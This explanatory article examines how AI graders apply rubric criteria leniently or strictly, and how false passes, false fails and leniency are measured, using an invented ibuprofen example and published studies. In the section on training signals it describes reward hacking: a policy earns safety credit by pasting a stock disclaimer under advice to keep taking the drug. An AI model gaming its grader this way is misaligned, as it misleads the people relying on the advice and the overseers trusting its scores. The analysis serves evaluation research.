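# Lenient and Strict Readings When AI Graders Score Open-Ended Work

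## What are lenient and strict readings of a grading criterion?

An AI grader is a language model that judges whether a piece of work meets written criteria. Teachers try AI graders on essays and exams. AI developers use them on medical answers, research reports, computer code and the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out many-step tasks on their own. Their main appeal is that they save human labor. Marking one long-form exam in a large course takes people hundreds of hours, according to Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*. Researchers also call the grader an LLM judge, or a verifier when another model trains on its verdicts.

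Some work, such as a maths problem with a numerical solution, doesn't need an AI judge because a short program can compare the answer with an answer key. Open-ended work has no key, because good answers to the same question differ too much for a program to match them against one model answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, makes this point about open-ended question answering. Open-ended work also has to be judged on several qualities. A medical answer, for example, can be accurate throughout and still leave out a crucial warning.

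Developers therefore write a rubric, a list of criteria for one task, usually weighted, and the grader decides whether the answer meets each one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items based on a reference answer to each question. They point out that an answer key is a rubric with a single criterion, "matches the known answer", and a weight of one.

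A grader can be given the criteria one at a time or all together. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, sends each criterion to the grader in a separate request, so that the judgment on one is less likely to affect the next. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the whole rubric into one request and ask for an explanation and a yes or no on every item.

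### From verdicts to a score

Take an invented case. A man writes that his back hurts, that he has taken ibuprofen every day for a month, and that he would like to know whether he can carry on. The rubric for his question has three criteria:

- "explains the main risks and advises seeing a doctor" (weight 5)
- "gives the maximum daily dose for use without a prescription" (weight 3)
- "recommends adding a second anti-inflammatory painkiller" (weight −2)

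The negative weight marks something a good answer avoids. Mahmoud and colleagues turn verdicts into a score with this formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. An answer earns the weight of every desirable item it meets and every undesirable item it avoids. Dividing by the sum of the weights' absolute values keeps the score between 0 and 1. An answer that does everything right gets (5 + 3 + 2)/10 = 1.0. If the grader decides it fails the criterion on risks and the doctor, the score drops to 0.5.

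Other scoring conventions change how much a single verdict affects the score. Rao and Callison-Burch subtract penalties, divide by the positive weights alone, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. The same failed criterion then lowers the answer's score from 1.0 to 3/8, or 0.375. A blank page scores 0 under their rule and 0.2 under the formula above, where it gets credit for not recommending a second painkiller. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so they don't need negative weights.

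### One criterion, four answers

A grader applying the criterion on risks and the doctor has to decide how much counts as an explanation and whether the advice must be direct. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) calls such criteria underspecified because they tend to define what the grader should evaluate but not how to evaluate it.

Suppose the man gets four answers. All of them state the right dose and none recommends a second painkiller, so their scores can differ only on this criterion.

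- The full answer explains that daily ibuprofen can make the stomach lining bleed and can damage the kidneys, and tells him to see a doctor about it this week.
- The half answer gives the same explanation and never mentions a doctor.
- The implied answer tells him that after a month it is time to book a kidney blood test and get a prescription to protect the stomach. It neither explains a risk nor mentions a doctor, though a reader can work out both.
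- The boilerplate answer tells him he can carry on, then closes with a stock notice: ibuprofen may irritate the stomach lining and cause bleeding, and may reduce blood flow to the kidneys; consult a doctor before taking any medicine.

A lenient reading sets a low bar for meeting the criterion. Here, an answer might pass if it covers most of what the criterion asks for, in some form. A strict reading sets a high bar. It might, for instance, require the answer to state both parts outright and apply them to this man's month of daily use.

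| Answer | Lenient reading | Score | Strict reading | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | met | 1.0 | met | 1.0 |
| Half | met | 1.0 | not met | 0.5 |
| Implied | met | 1.0 | not met | 0.5 |
| Boilerplate | met | 1.0 | not met | 0.5 |

Three of the four scores change by half the scale between the two halves of the table, although the work is the same. The flaws are also realistic. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the cases in which a grader had wrongly given credit. In one of the three main groups, the work lacked part of what the criterion required. In another, the grader had inferred unstated content or treated it as stated. They also describe boilerplate disclaimers as an easy way to satisfy criteria about safety.

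### Wording and purpose

How strictly a grader reads a criterion is separate from what it bases that reading on, though people often confuse the two. A grader can go by the criterion's literal wording or by its purpose, meaning what its author wanted it to achieve. Here, this criterion's author presumably wanted the man to understand what he is risking and to get himself examined.

Going by a criterion's wording can be stricter or more lenient than going by its purpose, depending on the answer. The implied answer contains no explanation and no advice to see a doctor, so a grader who goes by the wording fails it. A grader who goes by the purpose passes it, because a man who follows it will end up in front of a doctor with the right two concerns. The boilerplate answer contains every element the wording requires, so a grader who goes by the wording passes it. A grader who goes by the purpose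 fails it, because the man has just read that he can carry on.

Both graders agree on the other two answers, passing the full one and failing the half one. Each grader therefore passes two answers in total. They would look equally lenient if we only counted passes, although they disagree about two of the four answers.

The bar can also change while the basis stays the same. A literal grader can accept a bare list of side effects as an explanation, or it can require a mechanism for each. A developer who tries to stop a grader from passing the boilerplate answer by requiring explicit statements will make it fail the implied answer and still pass the boilerplate.

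### False passes and false fails

A grader gives a false pass when it credits work that does not meet the criterion, and a false fail when it rejects work that does. Statisticians call these false positives and false negatives.

A looser rule usually rejects fewer correct answers but accepts more wrong ones. This trade-off appears even when a program checks short factual answers without a language model. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching against the reference rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which looks for the reference inside the answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones.

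Whether a false pass or a false fail is worse depends on what the marks are for. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) treats a false pass as at worst lenient and a false fail as harmful, because it takes away points a student has earned. False fails lowered the final grade on three of the 61 exams in that study. A hospital checking medical answers might well consider a false pass worse.

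Both terms depend on a standard, and when a criterion is vague, that standard depends on how the criterion is read. If the criterion's purpose sets the standard, the lenient grader in the table makes two false passes (the half answer and the boilerplate), and the strict grader makes one false fail (the implied answer). If the wording sets the standard, the lenient grader makes false passes on the half answer and the implied answer, and the strict grader makes a false fail on the boilerplate.

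Researchers decide what counts as a correct grade in different ways. Habibullah and colleagues average the marks of two human graders, whose totals on one exam differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three stronger models, which they describe as a better reference and not as the truth. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) takes most of its standard from the graders it tests. It counts the majority verdict as correct when at least 90% of 60 grader set-ups agree, as they did on 553 of 600 items. A false pass shared by nearly all the set-ups would therefore not count as an error.

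### Three measures of leniency

Papers use "leniency" and its relatives for at least three quantities.

One is the false-pass rate, the share of unmet criteria that the grader credits anyway. Youden's J combines this rate with the corresponding false-fail rate by subtracting both from one. Mahmoud and colleagues instead give false passes as a share of all verdicts, so that agreement, false passes and false fails add up to 100%. This larger denominator makes the figure smaller.

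Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a grader's errors that are false passes. *SLMJury* (2026) reports this share as roughly 60 to 65% for its three best graders. The measure shows whether a grader's errors are mostly false passes or false failures, but not how often it errs.

An AI grader may score everything higher or lower than human markers do, by about the same amount each time. Educational researchers call this constant offset severity when they study human examiners, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applies the term to AI graders. Correlation with human marks cannot reveal the offset, because adding 100 points to every essay's score doesn't change the correlation. In that study, graders that correlated equally well with human marks could differ by as much as 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Adjusting scores against a sample of human-marked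 essays removed the offset, but the graders still disagreed about individual essays.

Two hypothetical graders show how much the measures can differ. Each gives 1,000 verdicts on answers that actually meet 500 of the criteria and miss the other 500.

| | Careful grader | Careless grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False passes | 9 | 100 |
| False fails | 1 | 100 |
| False-pass rate | 1.8% | 20% |
| Share of errors that are false passes | 90% | 50% |
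| Offset (criteria credited, against the true number) | +0.8 points | 0 |

The careful grader is much more lenient than the careless one when measured by the share of errors that are false passes, even though its false-pass rate is one-eleventh of the careless grader's. The careless grader has no offset because its mistakes cancel out in the average, yet it credits one unmet criterion in five. The share of errors is also unreliable when errors are rare. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's graders were right 96.5% of the time on average, which leaves about 21 mistakes in 600 verdicts to calculate it from. Of the three measures, the false-pass rate most directly shows how much bad work gets through.

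### Scores as a training signal

Developers also use rubric scores to train models, a practice known as rubric-based reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt (Gunjal and colleagues sample 16), and the grader scores each one. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each score with the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) gives answer $i$ with score $r_i$ the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, using the group's mean and standard deviation. *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds on a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If the four ibuprofen answers formed a group, the strict scores would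 average 0.625, so the full answer would be 0.375 above the average and the other three 0.125 below it. The lenient scores are all 1.0, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the comparison. Adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change the advantages, because subtracting the average removes it.

The policy learns whatever raises its score, which is only a proxy for the quality the developer wants. In reward hacking, the policy raises its score without improving the work, or while making it worse. If the grader accepts the stock notice, the policy can earn the five points for risks and the doctor by pasting that notice under any answer about ibuprofen, even one that tells a man who has taken it daily for a month to carry on. Shan and Shao use the term linguistic reward hacking for answers like this, which satisfy the literal wording of a criterion but violate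 its intended meaning. An exacting grader that goes by the wording would also accept the notice, because it explicitly includes both parts of the criterion.

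## How do AI graders decide whether a vague criterion is met?

Rubric writers can't foresee every answer, so developers put general rules for doubtful cases into the grader's prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues publish their rules in full. They sent the same text to the two graders they used in training and the three models on their reference panel, so any disagreement among the five comes from how each one applied the rules.

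### Rules in the grader's prompt

Under the main rule, an answer must meet every part of a criterion. The half answer from the ibuprofen example therefore fails, because it never mentions a doctor. The rule doesn't help with the implied answer or the boilerplate, because it doesn't specify how fully or directly an answer must meet each part. The grader also has to decide what counts as a part. "Explains the main risks" could be one part, or one part for each risk, in which case someone has to decide which risks are the main ones.

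Mahmoud and colleagues make an exception for lists of examples. If a criterion contains "such as", "for example" or "including", the answer need not cover every item on the list. In their example, a criterion asks for practical ways to use less electricity at home, such as turning down the thermostat, using LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices, and an answer that mentions only LED bulbs passes. This is more lenient than the rule it illustrates, since the criterion asked for "ways" and the answer gave only one.

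The exception stops a grader from treating suggested examples as requirements. It doesn't settle whether an answer passes if it gives its own example and none from the list. It can also cause false passes when the writer of a criterion uses "including" to introduce a requirement. A doctor who writes "explains the main risks, including kidney damage" probably wants the answer to mention kidney damage, but under this rule an answer that explains only stomach bleeding can pass. The instructions cause this error, so a more careful grader would make it too.

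For negative criteria, the grader must judge whether the statement is true of the answer, regardless of whether that is good or bad. If the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the answer is a one-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, the right verdict is no, which counts in the answer's favor. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, works the same way. A yes on a negative criterion means the answer has the fault and loses the points assigned to it. This convention prevents a grader from saying yes as praise. The grader must still judge how wordy an answer has to be to count as overly verbose.

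Negative criteria also reverse the effect of leniency, because a grader that readily decides a criterion is met will deduct points more often. Suppose an answer to the man with back pain remarks that some people take aspirin as well. A lenient grader would count this as "recommends adding a second anti-inflammatory painkiller" and deduct two points. Mahmoud and colleagues' training rubrics contained only positive weights, so their results don't show how graders handle negative criteria.

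Accuracy can also depend on whether the grader sees the criteria together or one at a time. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests graders on individual criteria for instruction-following tasks, found that they judged more accurately when they took one criterion at a time, and also when they reasoned explicitly. Doing both made different graders agree with each other more often. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that giving each criterion its own request changed graders' agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 percentage points. The difficulty of the criteria may explain the difference. Even GPT-4o and Claude 4.5, widely used as graders before newer models overtook them, struggled on *RubricEval*'s hard set.

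### Partial credit

A yes-or-no verdict forces the grader to treat the half answer as either complete or worthless on the criterion about risks and the doctor. Some developers allow something in between. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of research tasks with 2,593 expert-written criteria, proposes three levels. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains a model to research questions and write up the answers, scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which also uses the scores in training, has five levels and describes each one:

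- 4: the answer addresses all essential components explicitly and correctly
- 3: minor omissions or ambiguities
- 2: one or more essential parts missing
- 1: mostly generic, weak or poorly connected
- 0: required content missing or incorrect

The half answer lacks an essential part, so it gets a 2 on this scale, which is half the credit. Its total score becomes 0.75, between the 1.0 of the lenient reading and the 0.5 of the strict one.

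The other two doubtful answers are still hard to score. The implied answer, which tells the man to book a kidney test and get a prescription, gets a 3 if the grader considers the unstated advice an ambiguity, a 2 if the grader considers it a missing part, and arguably a 0 because required content is missing. The boilerplate answer states every component, which points to a 4, but it is generic and poorly connected to the man's case, which points to a 1. The level descriptions combine completeness with relevance, so they don't give a clear score to an answer that has only one of them.

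More levels give graders more boundaries to disagree about, but a one-level disagreement changes the score less. On this criterion, it changes the total score by 0.125 with five equally spaced levels, compared with 0.5 for a yes-or-no judgment.

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade open-text legal answers, reports that graders agree more on yes-or-no verdicts than on partial credit or finer labels. It adds that coarse labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. Two graders who would give an answer a 1 and a 2 on a five-level scale may both say no on a yes-or-no scale, which hides their disagreement.

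Grading scales vary. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which evaluates research agents on several benchmarks, grades one of them on five levels and *ResearchRubrics* with a yes or no, although that benchmark's creators had proposed three levels. Scores on such a benchmark are hard to compare unless each is reported with the scale used.

### What graders credit by mistake

The rules in a prompt don't show how a grader applies them, so Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 mistakes from their training runs. In each, the grader used for training credited a criterion that all three panel models rejected. GPT-5.4 then read each criterion and the graders' explanations, and wrote one sentence describing the requirement the training grader had failed to enforce. It had to leave out the subject matter so that mistakes in medicine and science could be compared. The researchers clustered these sentences into six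 types, and a smaller model assigned each case to one of them.

The examples in this table are invented, and all of them concern the man taking ibuprofen.

| Type of mistake | Share | Criterion | What the credited answer does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Only part of the criterion satisfied** | **36.0%** | | |
| Missing conjunct | 32.9% | "explains the main risks and advises seeing a doctor" | explains the risks and never mentions a doctor |
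| Incomplete enumeration | 3.1% | "names three warning signs that need urgent care" | names black stools and vomiting blood |
| **Implied content taken as stated** | **34.6%** | | |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | "states that long-term use can damage the kidneys" | tells him to book a kidney blood test |
| Missing support | 16.6% | "suggests paracetamol because it is gentler on the stomach" | suggests paracetamol and gives no reason |
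| **Match at the wrong level of detail** | **29.4%** | | |
| Concept substitution | 8.3% | "warns of bleeding in the stomach" | warns of heartburn |
| Topical alignment | 21.1% | "gives 1,200 mg as the daily limit without a prescription" | tells him to keep to the recommended dose |

Graders most often gave credit wrongly when an answer met one part of a criterion but missed another. Such answers received nearly a third of the wrong credits, although graders were explicitly instructed to say yes only if every part was there. Together with answers that left out required items or lacked support, they account for 52.6% of the wrong credits. In all of these cases, the grader credited an answer that contained only some of what the criterion required.

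Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones would keep a grader from passing the whole criterion when one part is missing, since each part would get its own verdict. But Nagl notes that splitting criteria into ever smaller items does not always help. Splitting also doesn't stop a grader from inferring content that the response leaves out or accepting a related concept in place of the required one.

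Surprisingly few of the graders' mistakes involve incomplete lists. Criteria that ask for a list carry about 18% of the weight in a sample of the rubrics, but incomplete lists account for only 3.1% of the mistakes. This comparison is loose because one figure measures weight and the other counts mistakes. Still, graders seem to find it easier to notice that a list is too short than that a reason is missing.

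GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two training graders, made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both. The proportions also stayed much the same across medicine and science, and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this pattern reflects fundamental limits of checking answers against rubrics rather than the weaknesses of a particular model.

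The two graders' mistakes may also be similar because both graders used the same rubrics. If many of the criteria have two parts, missing parts will be common among any grader's mistakes, whatever its abilities. The same model also described every case, which may have made the two sets of mistakes look more alike than they were. Separating these explanations would require knowing how often each type of mistake was possible.

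These are mistakes only by the panel's standard. The implied answer from the ibuprofen example would fall under inferred content, but a grader that follows the criterion's purpose would credit it. Some of the 17.9% in that row may therefore be readings that the criterion's author would have accepted.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with those of medical and science experts, who had given roughly 3,200 pass-or-fail verdicts in each field on answers from older models. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal importance and reaches 100 for a perfect match. The panel's joint verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. GPT-OSS-120B alone scored 80.2 and 80.1, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. These results give good reason to trust the panel over GPT-4o-mini. The case for trusting it over GPT-OSS-120B is much less clear, since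 that model matched the experts about as well as the panel did.

The cases also come only from credit that the panel refused. They contain no false fails, so they can't show how often graders read a criterion too strictly.

### Stricter and looser wording

If graders apply their own standard, a developer might try to state the right one in the criterion. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested how graders respond to this. The graders read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. The policy listed six kinds of violation, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing a user's data without authorization.

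The researchers wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy, both covering the same six categories. In the strict version, they used phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions", and told the grader to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. In the lenient version, they used "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly", and told the grader to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. For example, under the strict version, sharing any data with a third party was unsafe unless the user had authorized that exact recipient. Under the lenient version, it was unsafe if the user had clearly not authorized the recipient or if the disclosure caused significant harm. "Lenient" here means lenient towards the agent. A violation is a negative criterion, so the lenient policy sets a higher threshold for finding one.

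Four small, inexpensive models and one frontier model each judged 200 records under both policies. The records came from ASSEBench, a benchmark in which people labeled every record twice, once under a strict standard and once under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ.

| Grader | Verdicts that changed | Clear records | Ambiguous records |
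| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (frontier) | 59.0% | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 went from unsafe to safe, which was the intended effect of the looser wording, so graders do respond to words that set a threshold. But the same change of wording moved twice as many verdicts for DeepSeek-V3.2 as for Claude Haiku 4.5. A developer who adds "clearly and significantly" to a criterion can therefore predict the direction of the effect but not its size.

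The test also doesn't isolate the effect of those words, because each policy included a separate instruction for what the grader should do when in doubt. That instruction alone could account for many of the changes.

All four graders with separate figures changed their verdicts more often on ambiguous records than on clear ones, by 3 to 20 percentage points. Weng and colleagues treat this as a sign that the graders respond sensibly. Less reassuringly, the graders also changed their verdicts on 30 to 68% of the clear records. People had given each of these records the same label under a strict and a lenient standard, so switching standards should rarely have changed the verdict. ASSEBench's two standards may differ less than the two policies do, which would explain some of these changes but probably not all of them.

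Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning. A good grader should give the same verdict under either version. The rewrites changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moved exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved six properties of the original, including its scope, its exceptions and the level of risk it tolerated.

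Graders sometimes change their verdict when given the identical prompt again. This happened in 0.7 to 6.8% of repeated pairs, depending on the grader. After the researchers subtracted this rate, the remaining effect was 1.1 to 7.6% for the four small models, and there was none for the frontier model. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, at 9.1%.

In one case an agent had republished public-health material, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same label in all three runs. When synonyms replaced some of the policy's words without changing its meaning, the model's label for the same conduct changed to "unsafe", on the grounds that the agent had not checked whether it had permission to use copyrighted content.

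The results from Weng and colleagues suggest that graders mostly follow the bar in the text, with an error from irrelevant wording that is small for some models and considerable for others. Changing the bar from strict to lenient altered 32 to 71% of verdicts, while the average effect of equivalent rewrites stayed below 8% for every grader. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that graders respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". However, an error of a few percent can still matter when two systems have similar scores.

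### When a criterion has more than one right reading

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that some terms have several legitimate meanings, and that a model that picks one without saying so makes a choice that belonged to someone else. They call this ambiguity collapse. Their argument is an objection to treating every departure from the standard as a grader's mistake, as the discussion so far has done.

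They distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. A term is ambiguous if it has several meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is vague if it has one meaning with no clear boundary, as "tall" does. A developer can deal with ambiguity by defining the term, but the definition may still be vague. For example, defining "harmful" as "emotionally harmful" doesn't specify how upsetting a message must be. In the ibuprofen rubric, "explains" is ambiguous because it could mean naming a risk or describing how it comes about. "Main risks" is vague, and only a complete list of those risks would change that.

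Human graders also choose between meanings, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to worry more about models. One model may apply its choice across a huge number of cases. People tend to treat its output as the answer, whereas they might argue with a colleague's view. And a model's verdict usually lacks the identifiable authors and ways to appeal that exist when a court or a medical body settles the meaning of a term.

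OpenAI's test for political bias in ChatGPT uses a rubric grader. The rubric includes terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which mean different things in different political traditions. The grader has to settle on a meaning to produce a score, and the score then looks like the neutral application of a rule.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also discuss a study in which He and colleagues had a panel of models apply rules from Anthropic's constitution, a document of principles for training its models. The panel disagreed about what counted as a benefit to humanity in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues saw this as inconsistency and proposed more precise rules, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that reasonable people could disagree too. They think unanimous verdicts might be worse, because agreement would make it seem that only one reading existed.

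The paper illustrates its argument with examples but doesn't measure how often the choice of meaning does harm. It also acknowledges that a model must frequently pick one interpretation to be useful. A grader that can answer only yes or no has little alternative. Many prompts require a written explanation, which makes the choice a little more visible. But Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, ask only why the answer does or doesn't meet the criterion, so a grader can comply without mentioning that another reading would have reversed the verdict.

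One proposed remedy comes from content moderation. A model checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy, and the system sends the case to people as borderline if the verdicts differ. Results from Weng and colleagues cast doubt on this approach. For three of their four small graders, equivalent rewrites changed verdicts about as often on clear records as on ambiguous ones, within roughly one percentage point. Because only about a tenth of ASSEBench's records are ambiguous, a system that relied on such changes would probably send people mostly clear cases.

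Benchmarks for graders usually assign each criterion one correct verdict. *RubricEval*, for instance, uses an arbitration procedure to produce high-confidence labels. A single label is reasonable for a criterion such as "uses fewer than 200 words", but when competent readers disagree about whether a criterion is met, it marks one legitimate reading as an error.

Legal exams provide the best evidence that some criteria allow more than one acceptable answer. As Nagl describes, German law gives candidates an "answer latitude": an examiner may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. The solution can still earn fewer points than a better argument. Courts check whether examiners have respected this latitude. A grader that fails every answer that differs from the model solution therefore breaks the law.

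A rubric can cause this error. In one of Nagl's examples, a question worth four points decides whether a further step, worth six, arises. A candidate who defensibly answers no has nothing to write about the further step. A grader that checks all ten points against the model solution will count six of them as missing. Reading each criterion more leniently wouldn't help, because the answer doesn't discuss the further step. The grader needs a rule for when the step doesn't apply, and the examiner has to decide how many points a complete answer without that step should get.

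Experts disagree considerably when grading such work. In one study that Nagl cites, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts from a German mock exam, using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. Some of this disagreement comes from vague standards rather than real differences over the law. In another German study, the spread was 5.25 points without a points scheme and 2.94 with one, so more precise criteria can remove a large part of the disagreement.

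*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares AI graders with Thai bar examiners, who grade essays under a published regulation with eight tiers. The regulation gives no rule for one boundary between tiers, so more than one interpretation is legitimate there. According to Nagl's summary, agreement among three examiners was 0.75 where the regulation was explicit and 0.36 over all the answers, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Where there was no rule, 22 of 26 AI graders gave scores that fit the majority's reading or came close to it, and none reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible.

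The study covered only 15 answers, and the examiners disagreed about how to grade the same essay, not about whether a candidate's unusual solution was sound. Even so, adding more AI graders would have made the majority reading look more certain without representing the minority reading. A reference panel whose three members all reject an answer could likewise look certain while leaving out a minority reading.

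Nagl proposes that researchers testing a grader accept a set of grades wherever several are defensible. He cites a study in which graders chosen for how well they matched forced single labels performed up to 31% worse. He would also let the grader record "uncertain" and "not applicable" separately from "not met", and pass any solution the rubric doesn't cover to the examiner.

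## How lenient are AI graders when measured?

To count false passes, researchers need answers whose correct verdict is already known, so early studies used questions on which people hardly ever disagree. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) collected nine language models' answers to 400 trivia questions and had eleven models mark them against short reference answers. Individual human markers agreed with the human majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so an AI grader that disagreed with that verdict was almost certainly wrong.

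The paper describes each grader with two numbers. The grader recognizes the right verdict with probability $P_c$. Otherwise it guesses, and the guess is "correct" with probability $P_+$. A grader with no lean would have a $P_+$ of 0.5. Taken literally, this model implies

$$\text{false-pass rate} = (1-P_c)\,P_+ \qquad \text{false-fail rate} = (1-P_c)\,(1-P_+)$$

GPT-4 Turbo had a $P_c$ of 0.87 and a $P_+$ of 0.69, which gives a false-pass rate of about 9% and a false-fail rate of about 4%. Of the eight graders with published estimates, seven had a $P_+$ above 0.5, with Llama-2 70B the highest at 0.99. The exception was JudgeLM-7B, a small model built for grading, at 0.19. Thakur and colleagues concluded that models pass an answer when uncertain, and that small models do so more. The estimates support the first claim better than the second, since the grader with the highest $P_+$ is one of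 the largest.

The graders mostly had trouble with answers that were partly right. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were not specific enough, such as "Edward" where the key had "Edward VI". Rubric graders, too, most often overlook missing parts.

In the same paper, however, the graders that agreed best with people made more false fails than false passes. Both findings can be true if most of the answers were right, because only right answers can be falsely failed. Under the two-number model, GPT-4 Turbo's results would require more than 69% of the answers to be right, which is possible. Llama-3 70B's results would require more than 90%, which is unlikely in a set that included answers from Llama-2 7B. The two-number model probably doesn't describe every grader well.

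### Sixty graders with an answer key

Newer graders make far fewer mistakes, but most of those mistakes are still false passes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. They combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 graders. Each grader received the question, the answer and the reference answer, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% and averaged 96.5%.

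The choice of prompt affected the kind of errors much more than their number. The basic prompt gave a minimal instruction, the intermediate one added some detail and four examples, and the long one added principles, a procedure and more examples. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages, and each row covers about 12,000 verdicts.

| Prompt | Errors | False passes | False fails | Share of errors that are false passes |
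| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 406 | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Intermediate | 386 | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 475 | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The long prompt prevented about 80 false passes and caused about 150 false fails. Vaugrante and Hagendorff attribute the stricter grading to the amount of detail, but the prompt's content may matter more. The prompt included instructions to check the reasoning as well as the result, and to fail an answer for one critical error even if the final answer looked plausible. Some of the extra false fails may therefore come from graders following these instructions, since two thirds of the graders whose votes helped set the standard never received them.

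Switching only the model changed the share of false passes the most, by 23 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the prompt and 2 for reasoning effort. Graders made 623 errors at the default effort and 644 at low effort, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Graders with nearly the same accuracy can differ in leniency. Over all prompts, GLM-5.3 was right 96.7% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4%. But GLM-5.3 was lenient, with about 105 false passes and 16 false fails, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly strict, with 57 false passes and 72 false fails.

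Even this difference depends on the prompt, as the next table shows for six of the ten models. Each cell lists false passes, then false fails, for about 1,200 verdicts.

| Grader | Basic prompt | Long prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 / 2 | 61 / 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 43 / 5 | 36 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 / 7 | 18 / 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 / 9 | 22 / 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 / 4 | 22 / 54 |
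| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 / 9 | 4 / 25 |

With the basic prompt, all ten models made more false passes than false fails. With the long prompt, several made mostly false fails, but not always because they caught more wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra look much stricter by Vaugrante and Hagendorff's measure of leniency because they rejected many more right answers, but they let through at least as many wrong ones as before.

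The overall lean towards false passes also comes mostly from a few items. On 47 of the 600 items, fewer than 90% of the graders agreed, and the researchers decided the correct verdict by hand. These 47 items account for 1,004 of the 1,267 errors and about nine in ten of the false passes, so a few mistaken labels among them could noticeably change the measured lean. For the other 553 items, the standard was the graders' own consensus.

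Gemini 3.7 Flash made about 208 of the 862 false passes. It was grading answers from another Gemini model, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect something close to self-preference, a tendency to favor one's own output. Without Gemini 3.7 Flash, false passes would still make up 62% of the errors. A bigger limitation is that every question had a reference answer, so the graders had to decide whether two answers matched. That is usually easier than deciding whether a paragraph "explains the main risks".

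### Rubric graders and a reference panel

Error rates vary much more when graders work from a rubric. Before training any model, Mahmoud and colleagues tested seven candidate graders on answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. They compared each grader's verdicts with the majority verdicts of their reference panel, and each panel member's verdicts with those of the other two members. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

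| Grader | Medical: false passes | Medical: false fails | Science: false passes | Science: false fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
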